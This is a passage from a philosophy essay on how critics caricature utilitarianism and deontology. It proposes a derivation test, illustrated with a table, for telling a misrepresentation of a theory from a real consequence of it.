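These studies are a good reason to stop calling people utilitarians because they would push a stranger off a bridge, but they don't show that utilitarianism forbids pushing him. If pushing him would have the best results, a utilitarian has to say that it is right, however much she cares about strangers.

### Caricatures of deontology

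The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes various nonconsequentialist views as holding that morality is all about something like duty or respect for rights, "no matter the consequences". That description fits Anscombe's view of executing the innocent, but not Ross's view of promises. Consequentialists think that only consequences matter, so to disagree with them is to say that something else matters as well.

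Utilitarians also picture deontologists as people who worship rules. Smart aimed his charge of rule-worship at rule utilitarians, and it has some force against them because they value rules for the good they do. It has much less force against a deontologist who thinks that the surgeon owes it to his patient not to kill him. Such a deontologist is concerned about the patient, just as someone who repays a loan may be concerned about the lender rather than a rule about loans.

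Some deontologists do hold views as strict as the caricature. Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, so a critic who holds this against Kant is not attacking a straw man. Ross, however, can say that the duty to prevent a murder outweighs the duty not to lie.

A further complaint is that deontologists issue commands such as "do not kill" without explaining them. *A confusion about deontology and consequentialism*, an online post, says this complaint confuses normative ethics with metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how we could know. Deontology by itself doesn't explain how we know that killing is wrong, but consequentialism doesn't explain how we know that pleasure is good either. A commenter broadly agrees but points out that "Why is it wrong to kill?" is a normative question, which any normative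 theory should answer. Kantians answer it by appealing to Kant's basic principle of morality, and rule utilitarians by appealing to the good that a rule against killing does.

A deontologist whose foundation is contractualist can answer it too. A utilitarian who relies on a self-evident axiom of benevolence can't fairly object to a deontologist who instead treats her own principles as self-evident, as Ross did.

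### Telling a misreading from an unwelcome consequence

To test whether an objection misrepresents a theory, one can try to derive the consequence it attributes to the theory from the theory's own principle and the facts of the case. If the derivation requires an extra premise that the theory's defenders reject, the objection misrepresents the theory. If it requires no extra premise, the theory does have that consequence, however unlikely the case or unpleasant the result.

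| What the critic says | Extra premise needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians must calculate before every act | A criterion of rightness is also a decision procedure | Misrepresents the theory |
| Utilitarians must approve of any act that does more good than harm | No alternative would do better | Misrepresents the theory |
| Killing one to save five would be right if it had the best results | None | Real consequence |
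| Deontologists don't care about results | If anything besides results matters, results don't | Misrepresents the theory |
| Ross must sometimes prefer an act that does less good | None | Real consequence |

The defender's reply helps show whether the critic has attacked a straw man. If she denies that her principle has the implication, the critic should show how to derive it. If she says that the case would never happen, that our reaction to it is unreliable or that the result is acceptable, she concedes the reading and is arguing about how much the implication matters, and she may be right about that.

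Critics can also attribute the implication to the wrong version of a theory. Hooker's foundation is at least roughly utilitarian, but his code of rules would almost certainly forbid the surgeon to kill. Sometimes a defender changes a theory in response to an objection, as Mill did when he ranked pleasures by quality. In that case the objection was fair to the old version, and the new version needs a separate test.

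Williams's complaint that utilitarians find it *obvious* that Jim should shoot a captive partly fails this test. Their theory clearly implies that he should, but the theory itself may be doubtful, so it doesn't follow that he clearly should. Someone can be a utilitarian while thinking that the theory has only a 60 per cent chance of being true. If she also thinks that every rival theory forbids Jim to shoot, she should be only 60 per cent confident that he ought to. Williams's other complaint, about Jim's responsibility for deaths he fails to prevent, doesn't depend on how confident anyone is.

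The test applies to misreadings of arguments as well as of theories. In *Replacing unfortunate norms*, posted in February 2026, Chappell complains that some readers took an earlier argument of his as merely asking, again and again, how it could be wrong to bring about a better outcome. He had claimed that either consequentialism is correct or morality is lamentable, and that in the second case people who care about others should coordinate against it. These readers did misrepresent him, because they left out the second possibility, which allows that consequentialism might be false. But his argument needs the premise that people who care about others should prefer the better outcome even when somebody must be wronged to bring it about. Foot would reject that premise, and raising this objection on her behalf is not attacking a straw man.
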